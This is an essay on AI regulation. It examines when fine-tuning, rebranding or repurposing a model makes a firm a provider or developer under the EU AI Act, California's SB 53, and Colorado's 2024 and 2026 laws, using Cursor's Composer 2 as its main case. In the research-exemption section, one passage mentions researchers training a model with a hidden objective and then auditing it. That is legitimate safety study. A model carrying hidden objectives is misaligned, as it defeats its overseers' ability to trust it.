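Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. In March 2026 it released a programming model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the connection came out after Moonshot employees examined the model, and that a Cursor co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission "a miss". Moonshot then confirmed, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces,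 that Cursor had built on its model under an authorised commercial partnership. To compare the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train the base model, a regulator must first know that there was a base model, and Cursor did not disclose one at release.

A Cursor employee, Lee Robinson, then said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and Cursor did the rest. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. If Robinson meant a quarter of all the compute, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Kimi K2.5's, or nine times the one-third threshold. If he meant pretraining alone, Cursor's later reinforcement learning makes the ratio higher still. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a product page for the next version, Cursor puts its share of the compute at 85%. That is 5.7 times the compute used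 to train the base model, again Kimi K2.5, and 17 times the threshold.

Cursor's figures are round, and the company had a reason to stress its own contribution because it was being criticized for not saying where its model came from. But a modifier passes the threshold once its own training makes up more than a quarter of the combined total, and Cursor claims three quarters, so the figures leave a lot of room for error.

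#### What counts as Cursor's compute

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the work in detail but doesn't give the total training compute in FLOP. Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks many times and training adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score higher. The model generated its attempts on separate clusters of processors in the United States and Europe.

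It is unclear whether the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning counts. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Generating an attempt doesn't change any parameters, but the later update depends on it. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission uses a broader count that includes compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data. Its annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

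The ambiguity is unlikely to change the result for Composer 2. A full training pass takes about three times as many operations as generating the same text, so if Cursor trained once on every attempt, generation would account for about a quarter of the compute for reinforcement learning. Even if Cursor did only reinforcement learning, leaving out the generation would still leave 2.25 times the base model's compute. Bringing Cursor down to the one-third threshold would require excluding eight-ninths of its training compute.

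Other exclusions are clearer. Cursor does not have to count its evaluations, the experiments it ran on a smaller Qwen model to learn what worked, or the training of any model it used only for scoring. However, it used 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic to save time, and the Commission counts low-precision operations the same as any others.

#### Could Composer 2 be a systemic-risk model?

The broader count could also move Composer 2 into the EU's most heavily regulated class of models. According to the annex, when a model is built from existing parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If Cursor started from Kimi K2.5 and used three times its compute on top of it, Composer 2's total is four times that of Kimi K2.5, so it would exceed the threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

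Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The Commission's formula is meant for models that use all their parameters at once, so applying it to the 32 billion gives only a rough estimate. By that estimate, Kimi K2.5 would reach 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP after about 13 trillion tokens. The language models for which the Commission lists token counts, all far smaller, were trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion. It is therefore quite possible that Moonshot's model is below the EU's threshold and Cursor's is above it. The guidelines' section on modifiers deals only with base models that already have systemic risk, so this conclusion depends on the annex.

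#### Is a coding model general-purpose?

Cursor's best defence may be that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model. According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg that it was trained only on code and "won't help you do your taxes". He can't have meant all of its training, because Kimi K2.5 was a strong general-purpose model before Cursor began, and further training on code doesn't necessarily remove what a model already knows. The final guidelines count code as text, so the defence would depend on whether Composer 2 can still perform a wide range of tasks competently. Testing it on tasks other than programming could show this.

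If it can, the modification was almost certainly significant. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scores 61.3 and Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, Composer 2 scores 61.7 and Kimi K2.5 scores 47.3 when Cursor runs both models, although Moonshot reports 50.8 for Kimi K2.5.

Cursor's technical report and its Composer 2.5 page do not mention the AI Act, and the AI Office does not appear to have commented publicly on either model. One case is compatible with the Commission's expectation that few modifiers would qualify as providers. But Cursor crossed the threshold with two successive models through reinforcement learning, a common way to improve coding models. Cursor plans to train its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. It would then be a provider regardless of the one-third rule.

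Cursor also keeps training Composer on how people respond to it, and can release an improved version several times a day. Each update takes very little compute compared with a third of what was used to train Kimi K2.5, but a year of updates together might not. The Commission's guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, and do not explain whether a modifier should add successive ones together. If it need not, a company could stay below the threshold indefinitely by dividing a large modification into small ones.

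### California's two clauses

SB 53 has no ratio, so whether a firm that fine-tunes another company's model is a frontier developer depends on how two definitions in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code fit together. The compute of a frontier model includes fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but a frontier developer is someone who trains a model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount.

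Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just above the 10^26 threshold. If the law counts cumulative compute, the second company is a frontier developer. If it counts only the compute each company used, neither is. The model would then meet the definition of a frontier model, but no developer would owe any duties for it.

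Suppose training the base model took 2 × 10^26 operations and a two-person start-up fine-tunes it with 10^21 more, which costs about $700 at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the law counts cumulative compute, the start-up has trained a model above the threshold and becomes a frontier developer, with the lighter tier of duties. If it counts only the start-up's own compute, the start-up has no duties and the original developer keeps its duties.

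*California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, describes the threshold as including cumulative compute from the first training run and later modifications. That is right about the model, but whether it is also right about a firm that modifies it depends on how the two clauses fit together.

Supporters of the cumulative reading can point to the word "preceding", which suggests a model that already existed and might be someone else's. They can also explain the words about what the person has used or intends to use, which may be there only to cover a company partway through a training run.

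The own-compute reading still seems better. A start-up that spent $700 on fine-tuning has not "used", in the ordinary sense, the 10^26 operations that another company paid for months earlier. The clause on counting also has a purpose on this reading, because it stops a developer from training a model to just below the threshold, releasing it, and then treating later training as separate. A court could therefore apply both clauses by counting all the compute that the same person used, from the original run onward, but it might not accept this reading.

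Illinois may be riskier for firms that modify models, because its definition of a frontier developer, unlike California's, doesn't mention the compute the person has used. Someone in Illinois who fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations couldn't use the best textual argument available in California, and would have to argue that fine-tuning a finished model isn't training it.

### Airbnb, and the firms that might escape

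Curl suggested that Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned one for customer service, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

If the law counts cumulative compute, Airbnb would qualify only if the base model took about 10^26 operations or more to train, which nobody outside Alibaba can easily establish. Curl's article says the statute seems to require this reading, but doesn't discuss the words "the person has used". If the law counts only Airbnb's own compute, Airbnb would qualify only if it spent something like $70 million on computing for its customer-service bot.

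Curl also describes SB 53 as applying to companies with revenue above $500 million that train a frontier model. In fact, the law covers frontier developers of any size, and the revenue test only determines which of them count as large. This strengthens his example in one respect, because on the cumulative reading even a start-up with no revenue would become a frontier developer through the same fine-tuning. A company with revenue above $500 million, such as Airbnb, would become a large frontier developer and have to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, even if its model only answered questions about cancelled bookings.

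He also worries about the opposite error. If the law doesn't count cumulative compute, companies such as Cursor, the legal-software firm Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models and offer abilities at or near the frontier without being covered by it.

Judging by Composer 2, cumulative counting would do less about this than Curl hopes. By the same rough formula, Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, far more than any figure in the Commission's list. Even at four times Kimi K2.5's total compute, Composer 2 is probably well below California's threshold. Yet on Cursor's own benchmark it scores between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A model this capable at programming escapes SB 53 because the 10^26 threshold is high, whichever company's compute the state counts.

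Curl proposes a middle path that counts cumulative compute but limits frontier developers to companies with a substantial AI development business. It would cover Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. He concedes that some cases would be ambiguous. Cursor trains its own models and would presumably count, but a law-software firm that fine-tunes one model a year might not. He wants California's Department of Technology to make the change and says it can update the definition. The current definition does not depend on what business a developer is in, so officials could hardly reach this result by interpretation alone.

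### Lines that other drafters chose

California's legislature had already written a clear rule in the vetoed SB 1047, under which a firm would become a model's developer if its fine-tuning crossed thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. According to Pistillo and Villalobos's summary of the final bill, unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software and copies with lighter fine-tuning were classed separately as derivatives. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold from 2027.

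Airbnb's hypothetical customer-service bot would have been far below that threshold, and SB 53 has no equivalent. Falling prices would have loosened the rule, though, just as they would have loosened the bill's $100 million test. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million. At the usual rate of decline, the same fine-tuning would have cost less than $10 million a little over two years later, and the bill would no longer have covered it.

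Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower line. They estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They therefore recommended that US officials count fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original compute toward the 10^26 threshold in the Biden order, which was then in force. The evidence for the exact figure is limited, because none of the three model families in their chart reaches 14.4%. They also acknowledge that current estimates of how much compute such techniques save come from experiments designed for other purposes. Their proposal covers how to count compute but not which of the two companies is the developer.

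The table applies each rule to four hypothetical modifications, assuming the modifier knows the base model's compute. The last row uses the proportions Cursor claimed for Composer 2.

| Base model (FLOP) | Fine-tuning (FLOP) | EU one-third rule | SB 53, cumulative | SB 53, own compute | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^21 | Not a provider | Frontier developer | Not covered | Not a new covered model | Fine-tuning doesn't count |
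| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | Not a provider | Frontier developer | Not covered | New covered model | Counts; total above 10^26 |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Not a provider | Frontier developer | Not covered | Not a new covered model | Counts; total above 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Provider | Not covered | Not covered | Not a new covered model | Counts; total below 10^26 |

The EU rule and the cumulative reading of SB 53 give different results in every row. The EU's ratio covers companies that do most of the training themselves, at any scale above its minimum, while a cumulative total covers any company that fine-tunes a large enough model, even slightly. The ratio is much better for identifying the company responsible for what is new in a model, and it would not have covered Airbnb.

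Neither approach covers a small modification that makes a model much more dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model at narrow tasks even when its general ability hardly changes, and for some risks, improvement at one narrow task is enough. Legal scholars have proposed a hybrid test for the AI Act that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check on whether the modification introduces a new risk or makes an existing one worse. Fine-tuning a model for customer service should pass this check easily, but fine-tuning it to write malicious software should fail even if it used little compute. The drawback is that every fine-tuner would have to assess risk, including the many small ones who need only do a simple division under the one-third rule.

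## When using, rebranding or integrating AI changes a company's legal role

Under the EU's AI Act, a company can take on a developer's duties by rebranding an AI product or changing its purpose, even if it hasn't trained a model. Neither change has a compute threshold that the company could check beforehand.

The Act regulates models and systems separately. A system is the finished product that people use, such as a recruitment tool, and usually contains a model. Systems for certain sensitive purposes, including hiring, lending and education, count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties, and a deployer, which only uses it, has far fewer.

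### How an employer becomes a provider

A hypothetical haulage firm with 120 employees pays a software vendor for a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider and the firm is a deployer, whose main duties are to follow the vendor's instructions and have a competent person oversee the ranking. Article 25 lists what would make the firm a provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official EU page, gives the wording as amended in July 2026.

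If a firm replaces the vendor's brand on an applicant-ranking tool with its own, the firm becomes the provider. This helps settle who is responsible for the product, since applicants and regulators will go to the company whose name they see, but the tool ranks applicants exactly as before and is no more dangerous. The firm can avoid the change of role with a contract that leaves the duties with the vendor, though a small customer on standard terms may struggle to get one.

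Suppose instead that the firm keeps the vendor's name but retrains the tool on its own records of which drivers stayed longest. The firm becomes the provider if this is a "substantial modification". The Act counts a change as substantial if the vendor did not plan for it when first assessing the tool, and if it affects either the tool's compliance with the high-risk requirements or its intended purpose. The amount of training is irrelevant. Even brief retraining could teach the tool to prefer men if nearly all of the firm's past drivers were men. But the firm could remain a deployer if the vendor had planned for customers to retrain the tool and had assessed the consequences, so the firm's role depends partly on vendor records that it may never have seen.

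The firm might also cancel the tool to save money and have its general office chatbot score applicants. The chatbot was not high-risk while staff used it to draft emails, but hiring is a high-risk purpose, so the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps by writing a single paragraph of instructions. It is less clear whether the firm becomes a provider if a manager once pastes a few CVs into the chatbot. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider specifies, and ignoring that purpose is arguably not the same as modifying it. A standing instruction to score every applicant looks much more like a modification.

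As provider, the firm has to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, test the system's accuracy and put it through a conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before use. These duties are a heavy burden for a haulage company, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to National Law Review.

The firm may also get help from the original provider, which loses that role when someone else takes it on but must still cooperate. Under the amended article, cooperation includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. A supplier is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The exception can only fit the chatbot, since the ranking tool was high-risk from the start. So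 the firm can demand help with a hiring tool it has renamed or retrained, while the chatbot's supplier can probably refuse if its terms of use include one line ruling out such a change. The firm would then have to assess a system that nobody designed for hiring, without the documents it needs.

This appears to be deliberate. Article 25 applies to "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" and mentions general-purpose systems by name, so its drafters evidently considered people who put such systems to new uses. The law also has the most reason to intervene in the chatbot case, because an untested tool is deciding who gets an interview. A firm that only changed a system's name has a stronger complaint that the law covers too much.

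The firm would still be a provider if it wrote its own ranking tool. The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* reproduces, includes anyone who develops a system and "puts the AI system into service under its own name". A firm that builds a tool only for its own use is therefore that tool's provider from the start.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each component supplier about the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule requires a start-up that gives away such a model to have an agreement with every company that builds it into a hiring tool, including companies it has never heard of.

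### Models whose licences exclude Europe

A business that builds someone else's general-purpose model into a product, without changing the model, usually has no duties for the model itself. In its note *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the law firm Slaughter and May considers such a business unlikely to fall under the model rules, though the business may be the provider of the system it has built. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines make an exception that depends on what the original developer has done.

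The exception concerns models that a developer first supplies outside the EU. If a customer builds such a model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission treats the model as having reached the EU market. The developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the company selling the product becomes the provider. The Commission wanted someone to be responsible for every general-purpose model in use in the EU. The comparison of drafts in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) suggests that the Commission added this case only in the final version, so companies that commented on the draft had no chance to object.

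The rule gives developers a reason to exclude the EU market in their contracts. If a small Korean laboratory licenses a general-purpose language model to a Japanese games company under a contract that does not mention Europe, and the company sells the game in France, that decision makes the laboratory a provider under EU law. A sentence in the contract excluding the EU market would have given the provider's duties to the games company instead.

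Some open-weight licences already exclude the EU. Tencent (2025), the Chinese technology company, released its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 under terms that do "not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". The AI Act can't be the whole reason, since it is not law in the United Kingdom. Meta also had a motive other than the AI Act when it decided in 2024 to keep its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU. According to the news report *Meta won’t bring future multimodal AI models to EU*, it was concerned about whether data-protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' data.

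#### A small European integrator

If a six-person company in Lisbon built HunyuanImage 3.0 into software that makes pictures for furniture catalogues, its first problem would be copyright, because the licence does not permit use of the model in Portugal.

If the company sells the software anyway, it may well be the model's provider under the guidelines. It could argue that Tencent is the provider, because anyone in Lisbon can download the model from a public website, and the Commission's examples of placing a model on the EU market include uploading it to a public repository for download. Tencent would reply that its licence explicitly excludes the EU. The guidelines do not settle whether a licence exclusion is enough when people in the EU can still download the model.

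If Tencent's argument prevails, the Lisbon company has a provider's usual documentation and copyright duties for the whole model, even though Tencent has the records. It can't limit these duties to its own changes, as a fine-tuner can, because it has made none. A company that used no training compute could therefore have more to document than one that spent months fine-tuning.

The exemption for open-source models would not apply either. The Commission grants it only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and a licence that excludes the whole EU does not meet that condition.

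The company's sensible choice is a different model, and even Meta now offers one whose licence has no territorial limit. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a multimodal model that Meta released in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

The exclusion rule probably catches few companies by accident, because selling EU customers a product built on an excluded model will nearly always breach the model's licence too. The companies most at risk are those that never read the licence, or that built a product lawfully elsewhere and later accepted European customers. These terms do cause confusion. In *Hunyuan License?*, a forum post about an earlier Tencent video model, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use the model at all, or publish videos made with it. But that is one person's question, and making a video with a model does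 not make anyone its provider.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

A company may face the duties for models if it changes the model, or the duties for systems if it changes the product around it. However, the AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found the same imbalance elsewhere. They screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of an AI model or a related term. Most of the definitions in laws and standards derive from frameworks of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the researchers argue that the OECD's later revisions made the ambiguity worse.

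For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the design that determines how the parameters work together. A system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By this definition, the haulage firm changes the system when it writes instructions for the chatbot, connects it to a database or filters its answers. It changes the model when it retrains the ranking tool. An adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters added to an otherwise unchanged model, is a less obvious case, but it seems to belong to the model because its parameters are trained.

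A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had built around the model had elicited the material. A rule that covered only changes to a model's parameters would not have applied to what they did.

Italy's data-protection authority faced the reverse problem when it banned ChatGPT in 2023, objecting to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. These changed the product, but the personal data may have remained in the model's parameters. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, used the distinction as a defence, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral model separate from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United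 States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The Clearview case is weaker evidence that the definition matters, because the researchers attribute the different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law.

The proposed definition would make it easier to tell who changed what, but it wouldn't show how much a change matters. A long set of instructions can alter a chatbot's behaviour more than a little fine-tuning does.

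### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A clear threshold also lets companies see how to stay below it. A business that wants a chatbot to answer customers in its own style could fine-tune an open-weight model on past conversations. It could instead store the conversations in a searchable database and have its software add the most relevant ones to each prompt. The second method uses no training compute, so it cannot make the business a provider under the one-third rule, however much it changes the chatbot's answers.

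Prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it spares most companies very few legal obligations, and the choice matters mainly where the Commission's lower fallback threshold applies. Even then, choosing prompting is poor evidence that a company wanted to avoid the law, because prompting is usually cheaper than fine-tuning and easier to undo.

Article 25 concerns AI systems, so the haulage firm can become a provider through its written instructions to the chatbot alone. To remain a deployer, it would have to stop using the chatbot to score applicants, which is presumably what the legislature wanted from a firm unwilling to assess the risks.

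A company that uses a general-purpose model only internally can still be its provider. The Commission regards such a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model to handle loan applications would probably be a provider, even if no customer ever used the model directly.

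### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions about people in 2024 and replaced it in 2026. Both versions use the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but define it differently.

Under the 2024 act, a company became a developer if it deliberately changed an AI system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Even a small change could meet this test. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees did not have to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments or publish a statement about its systems, provided that, among other conditions, it did not train the system on its own data. A 40-person competitor of the haulage firm would have lost this exemption by retraining a ranking tool on its own hiring records.

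Businesses had criticised the 2024 act for the breadth of its risk-management and assessment duties, according to a law firm's alert (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision-making technology*, 2026). The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). These dates make the process look a little faster than it was, because a working group under the governor had spent six months on the rewrite, according to testimony described in Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026).

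The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or essential government services. A company that modifies a system now becomes a developer only if the change materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use and the system becomes covered as a result. Retraining a hiring tool so that it prefers men does not change its use, so it no longer makes the haulage firm a developer. Turning a general chatbot into a hiring tool does change its use, but the firm is probably exempt because the act excludes anyone who develops and uses a system for internal purposes without making it available to others for such decisions.

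If the firm hired in Colorado as well as in the EU, its role would differ as follows.

| What the firm does | EU, Article 25 and provider definition | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the vendor's ranking tool unchanged | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Puts its own name on the tool | Provider, unless a contract leaves the duties with the vendor | Deployer | Deployer |
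| Retrains the tool on its own hiring records | Provider, if the change is substantial | Developer, if this adds a foreseeable risk of discrimination | Deployer |
| Has its office chatbot score applicants | Provider | Developer, if this adds a foreseeable risk of discrimination | Probably deployer |
| Builds its own tool for internal use | Provider | Developer and deployer | Deployer |

The 2026 act removes almost every way a company could accidentally become a developer, but it has no exemption for small deployers. A five-person landlord that screens tenants with scoring software has the same duties as a national chain. These duties are lighter than they were in 2024. A deployer must notify people before using the technology and keep records for three years. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days what part the technology played and, on request, provide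 a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

Under Colorado's act, developers mainly have to give deployers documentation and notice of important updates, and only for uses they marketed, configured or contracted for. A chatbot company can stay out of the act if nobody intends or sets up its product for covered decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids them. As in the EU, prohibiting a use in the terms helps the supplier. A customer who ignores the prohibition is better off in Colorado than in the EU, because a Colorado deployer has to pass on details about the technology only to the extent that the developer has supplied them.

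The haulage firm also remains responsible for discrimination. In a lawsuit under the state's existing anti-discrimination law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract generally can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

Employers in Colorado can also avoid the act by changing what the tool produces. The act does not cover software that only summarises information for a human reviewer, without a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A firm could therefore replace its ranked list with a paragraph about each applicant. If every paragraph opened with the applicant's employment gaps, recruiters might reject much the same people as before, and the firm would claim that it owed them no notice. The attorney general may issue rules on what counts as material influence, which could bring some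 of these summaries under the act.

#### Estimating who is covered

The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. This gives some idea of how much enforcement the legislature expected, but not of how widely the law applies. Thousands of employers could be deployers without adding to the department's workload, as long as nobody complained about them.

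Asking businesses whether the law covers them would not be much more reliable. A haulage firm may not know that its recruitment software ranks applicants, and would wrongly answer no. A shop whose chatbot only gives opening hours might answer yes because it remembers the criticism of the 2024 act. Businesses that want a law weakened also have a reason to lean towards yes. A more reliable survey would ask what a company's software does and have researchers apply the legal definition, although the answers would still depend on how well the company understood its software.

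From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct a violation, with separate figures for developers and deployers. These reports will be more reliable than companies' own guesses, but they will count only the companies that officials pursued. The reporting requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so there will be only two reports unless the legislature acts.

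## Researchers and evaluators under AI law

University researchers and safety testers train, modify and publish models, the same acts that make companies providers or developers under AI laws. Exemptions from the resulting duties differ from one law to the next. The EU exemption depends on the purpose of the work, while New York's depends on the institution doing it. California's definitions don't exempt academics, but the one for "deploy" excludes some sharing of models with testers.

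### "Sole purpose" in the AI Act

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they are developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing or development that happens before a system or model goes on the market or into service, even when the aim is a commercial product. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls these the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption.

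To qualify for the scientific exemption, a system must be both built and used for research. A university that builds a program to analyse cancer images, and runs it only in the laboratory, is exempt. If a hospital starts diagnosing patients with the program, the exemption ends. A university that buys a company's lung-cancer tool purely for research is not exempt, because the company built the tool to sell. Meszaros and colleagues could not classify a case in which developers set out to build a melanoma detector for patients, change their minds halfway and finish it as a research tool. Read literally, the law rules out the exemption because of the original plan, which they consider illogical.

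Losing the exemption may have little effect. The university that bought its tool is only using the company's system, so the company remains the provider and the university has at most a deployer's duties.

The development-phase exemption has no such test of purpose, but it does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Act never defines those conditions. Suppose a hospital lets a developer install a device that records consultations and sends them to a laboratory, where a diagnostic program makes predictions that no doctor sees. Meszaros and colleagues think this may count as real-world testing, since the program is performing the task it was designed for. The developer would then need official approval, the patients' consent and an end date for the test. If the device only checked whether the data connection worked, the exemption would probably still apply.

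The Act also leaves "scientific" undefined, though a recital contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, suggests borrowing two tests from EU chemicals law, based on the scale and purpose of the work. Under these tests, the exemption probably covers "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it. In one such experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and then audited it. Training methods that patch weaknesses in a company's current product would not qualify.

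Pistillo points out problems with both tests, size and purpose. Some scientific projects are very large, such as the collaboration that announced the Higgs boson, which had around 3,000 authors. Purpose is also unclear, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in the next commercial model.

The research exemption in Article 2(6) poses a further difficulty for evaluators because it refers to AI systems *or* AI models. A tester usually takes a commercial general-purpose model and wraps it in software made only for the experiment. The experiment may be exempt if only the resulting system has to be purely scientific, but almost no test of a commercial model qualifies if the model has to be purely scientific too. Pistillo does not settle which reading is correct. Under either reading, the tester is unlikely to become the model's provider, because the one-third rule requires far more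 compute than an ordinary experiment uses.

### When a conference paper comes with a model

Machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release code and models with their papers so that others can check and extend the results. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026), a position paper that first appeared in June 2025, argues that researchers who follow this custom can lose their exemption.

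The exemption in Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and the one in Article 2(8) ends when either happens. Placing on the market means supplying something for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, and a free download can count. A group that uploads its system to Hugging Face, or puts a working demonstration on its website, may therefore lose both exemptions. Wernick and Meding doubt the argument that uploading is part of research. The Oxford dictionary defines research as systematic investigation, which a group can finish without uploading anything. A dictionary is weak authority here, though, since many researchers would say that a result nobody can reproduce is not finished.

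A better reply is that a university giving away a model is not engaged in commercial activity. The EU's official guide to its product rules calls for a case-by-case assessment of this, based on how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding favour a much broader reading, covering professional activity generally. They argue that a narrow reading would defeat the Act's purpose, because the Act names public authorities among possible providers and many high-risk uses are in government.

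That does not quite follow, because a public authority that builds a system for its own use puts it into service, and the definition of "putting into service" has no commercial condition. The Act would still cover a job centre that scored benefit claimants with its own software, even if a university's free download were not commercial. For general-purpose models, however, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines support Wernick and Meding, giving the upload of a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

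Most published research models are probably safe whoever is right, because they are neither general-purpose nor part of a high-risk system. The releases to worry about are of two kinds:

- **A general-purpose text model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.** Releasing one would probably make a university its provider. Even under an open licence, it would owe the copyright policy and the training summary. That is unwelcome work for a research group, but far less than Wernick and Meding imply when they write that researchers would face the same requirements as Meta, Google or Anthropic.
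- **A public demonstration in a high-risk field, such as one that ranks job applicants.** From December 2027 at the earliest, its provider would have to manage risks and keep documentation for as long as the system existed, which a laboratory could hardly do once the doctoral student who built it had left.

Wernick and Meding suggest that a group could release only a model's parameters, because the high-risk duties attach to systems, or state that the release is intended for scientific research. But a general-purpose model whose licence limits use to research does not count as open-source under the Commission's guidelines, so the group would lose the exemption from documentation.

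The Act's practical effect on research is hard to predict. Wernick and Meding put the chance that it will influence research above 50%. They base this on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which caused difficulties for medical research that took years to become apparent. They cite no researcher who has been penalised, and they concede that research organisations are an unlikely priority for enforcement. They are more concerned that university legal departments may block releases to be safe. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million, so even slight doubt could lead a cautious lawyer to refuse.

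Research on banned practices is riskier. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, even for people using a system that someone else built. Wernick and Meding think an institute that studied such a system in-house could be liable as a deployer, and that the exemption leaves very little room even for examining one.

### Research as a loophole

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, worry that companies will use the same exemptions to avoid regulation. They looked for ways a company could save money by obeying the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial research from its exemption, so a company could restructure its work as science, publish nothing useful, keep talented researchers away from competitors and build up patents. Once its rivals had gone, it could give up the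 exemption and start selling. Data or models from exempt research could also end up in products while managers avoided finding out. The researchers compare such uses of the exemption to Japan's whaling, which killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from whaling limits.

They acknowledge that there is little documentation of companies doing this under the AI Act. The research label also helps a company less than it might seem. Before release, Article 2(8) exempts the company's development work whether or not that work is scientific. After release, the company would have to show that science was the system's only purpose. The label therefore mainly helps companies that already use a system for practical purposes while claiming to study it. Hoarding researchers and patents harms competition, but a company can hoard them without any exemption.

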